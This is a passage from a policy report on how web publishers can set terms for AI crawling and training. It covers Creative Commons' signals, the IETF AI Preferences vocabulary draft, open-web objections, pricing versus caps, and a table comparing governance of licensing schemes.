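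Creative Commons wants the terms to be legally enforceable and accepts that this means looking beyond copyright, on which all its existing licences depend. Copyright does not protect facts and may not cover AI training in every country. Contracts could protect a collection that users must sign up to reach, but they are hard to enforce against a crawler that has not signed up.

It rejects the claim that AI models cannot credit their sources, and blames the lack of credit on design choices. Its immediate demand is only that systems that look up pages before answering should cite them, since these systems can identify the pages they used. That is technically reasonable, but few people click links inside AI summaries, so credit alone would send few readers back to the original sites.

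In May 2026 Creative Commons was holding a design workshop in London, looking for organisations to test the signals later in the year and trying to raise $5 million. The signals therefore had no record of use to judge them by.

### The preferences standard

All these systems would work better with a common vocabulary that all crawlers could interpret. In January 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group called AI Preferences to agree on one. The group was due to finish in August 2025, but the deadline was later moved to August 2026, according to its official history, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

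Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) explains that work on the vocabulary stalled after a meeting in July 2025, partly because publishers wanted it to cover more than training. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes a deeper problem that emerged in a final round of comments that September. AI is a technique that search engines use throughout their work, so a site that refused "AI" could be refusing search, translation and tools for disabled people. The group decided to define purposes instead.

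The draft of September 2026, by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has three:

- AI training: using a page to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content
- AI use: feeding a page to such a model when the user has not supplied it directly
- Search: helping people to find the page, with a link to it and excerpts but no generated summaries

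A newspaper that wants readers from search but no part in chatbots would write:

```
train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

Permission for search overrides the other two categories, so a search engine could still train a model on the newspaper's articles, as long as it used the model only to run the search service. If two statements about the same page conflict, the stricter one applies. If a site publishes no statement, it has expressed no preference, and the draft does not specify what crawlers should assume.

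The AI use category matters most for answer engines, which can draw readers away from a page without having trained on it. The August draft did not include the category. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that supporters of the category argued that crawling for AI answers was replacing search traffic, which hurt small publishers, and that chatbots damaged publishers' reputations by mixing up recipes and travel itineraries.

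The group has not settled what "supplied directly" means. If pasting a web address into a chatbot counts, companies could keep fetching pages for users regardless of the site's stated preferences, as OpenAI already does.

The draft carries a notice that none of it reflects consensus. In July 2026 the IETF listed the companion document, on how to attach preferences to a page, as expired. According to the group's mailing list, in early November the chair was still collecting proposals on open issues and polling members about another meeting in February 2027.

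### The objection from open-web campaigners

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) directs its objection to site owners' vetoes at this work. In an article that appears in full in Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, it argues that neutral technical standards should not become a way to charge for access, and warns that some countries could make the preferences legally binding. EFF is more worried about a second IETF group, Web Bot Auth, which is working on the cryptographic signatures for bots, because sites could use them to admit only crawlers that had paid.

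Supporters first answer that a preference blocks nothing. Keller and Thomson state that recipients may choose whether to follow a preference, and that it does not affect exceptions to copyright. This is true of the draft but does not fully answer the objection, because they also intend the draft for places where expressing a preference creates a legal duty, as it already can in the European Union.

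Their second answer is that doing nothing also closes the web. Commenters on the Techdirt article argued that sites overwhelmed by crawlers will shut down, which is worse for researchers than a block. Techdirt's editor replied that the site does nothing to stop scrapers and has had little trouble, which shows that the burden varies greatly between sites.

An explicit list of protected uses would narrow the dispute. At the April meeting, some participants wanted examples such as research and accessibility, so that cautious libraries and universities would know the vocabulary did not take away their rights. Another objected that granting exceptions went beyond the group's task. Creative Commons has proposed additions to the vocabulary to protect such uses. Digital Medusa's *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* raises the harder case of a broad refusal that also stops the summaries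 and translations some readers depend on, even though the publisher wants those same readers to return to its site.

### Prices, licences and stints

A stint fixed the number of animals on a pasture, however profitable each one was, whereas a price lets users choose the number. In the ten-herder example, a fee of 0.5 would raise some money, but an owner who gains 0.7 from adding an animal would still add it.

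A price also has to rise when the gain from use grows, as it did on Dartmoor under the subsidies, whereas a fixed limit can stay the same. An AI company's gain from fresh pages probably grows with the number of people using its chatbot, so a fee set in 2026 could soon be too low to affect its behaviour.

Prices are better than stints where some heavy use is worthwhile. If the owner in the example had to pay 2.7, the full loss to everyone else, they would still put an animal worth 4 on the pasture but not one worth 1, whereas a stint would treat both animals alike.

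A flat-fee licence may not limit anything. A Wikimedia Enterprise customer with unlimited requests pays nothing extra for another million, although this does little harm when the data arrive in an efficient stream. A licence for a newspaper's archive does not limit how many readers a chatbot draws away from the newspaper, though the income may pay for new reporting. Wikimedia's hourly quota on requests, which applies whether or not anyone pays, is the closest of these measures to a stint, a cap on how much each commoner may use.

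### Who governs the schemes

| Scheme | Who sets the terms | Who pays, and for what | If a company ignores the terms | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia Enterprise | Wikimedia Foundation | Large users, for fast delivery | Quotas and blocks | Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others have signed |
| Charge per crawl | Site owner, within Cloudflare's system | Crawler's operator, per request | No page | Experimental |
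| Really Simple Licensing | Publisher, or the collective for its members | AI company, for example per answer | A block or a lawsuit | Backed by publishers and platforms |
| Creative Commons' signals | Each collection, from standard options | Heavy users meet extra conditions | Intended to be enforceable in law | Pilots planned |
| IETF preferences | Each site, in the IETF's vocabulary | Nobody | Nothing, unless a law applies | Draft without consensus |
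| Commons levy | Undecided | AI companies, for high-volume use | Undecided | Proposal |

None of these schemes is a commons in Ostrom's sense, where most people affected by the rules can help change them. A company runs the pay-per-crawl system, and a publishers' group runs the licensing standard. Publishers can join the RSL Collective, but volunteers who answer questions on a forum have no vote in it unless the forum's owner gives them one.

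Wikimedia's editors have more influence because they help choose some of the Foundation's trustees, but they do not approve its contracts. Publishing the fees and letting editors vote on a cap would address much of Khattar and Kostakis's objection, and neither step needs a new law. Customers might resist disclosure, and a vote could cost the Foundation money.

The IETF is the most open of the bodies, because anyone can join its mailing list and speak at its meetings. This openness favours people whose employers pay them to attend week after week. EDRLab, which took part in the April meeting, complained that the group had spent most of its time refining the search category and had set aside the question of AI answers, which EDRLab considered more important.

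AI companies have moved faster on the rules that suit them. In December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation to govern the protocols AI agents use to connect to websites and data. Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Bloomberg and Cloudflare joined them. Open Future argued the next day that Wikimedia should ask for a seat, because no member represented the people who write and maintain free knowledge.
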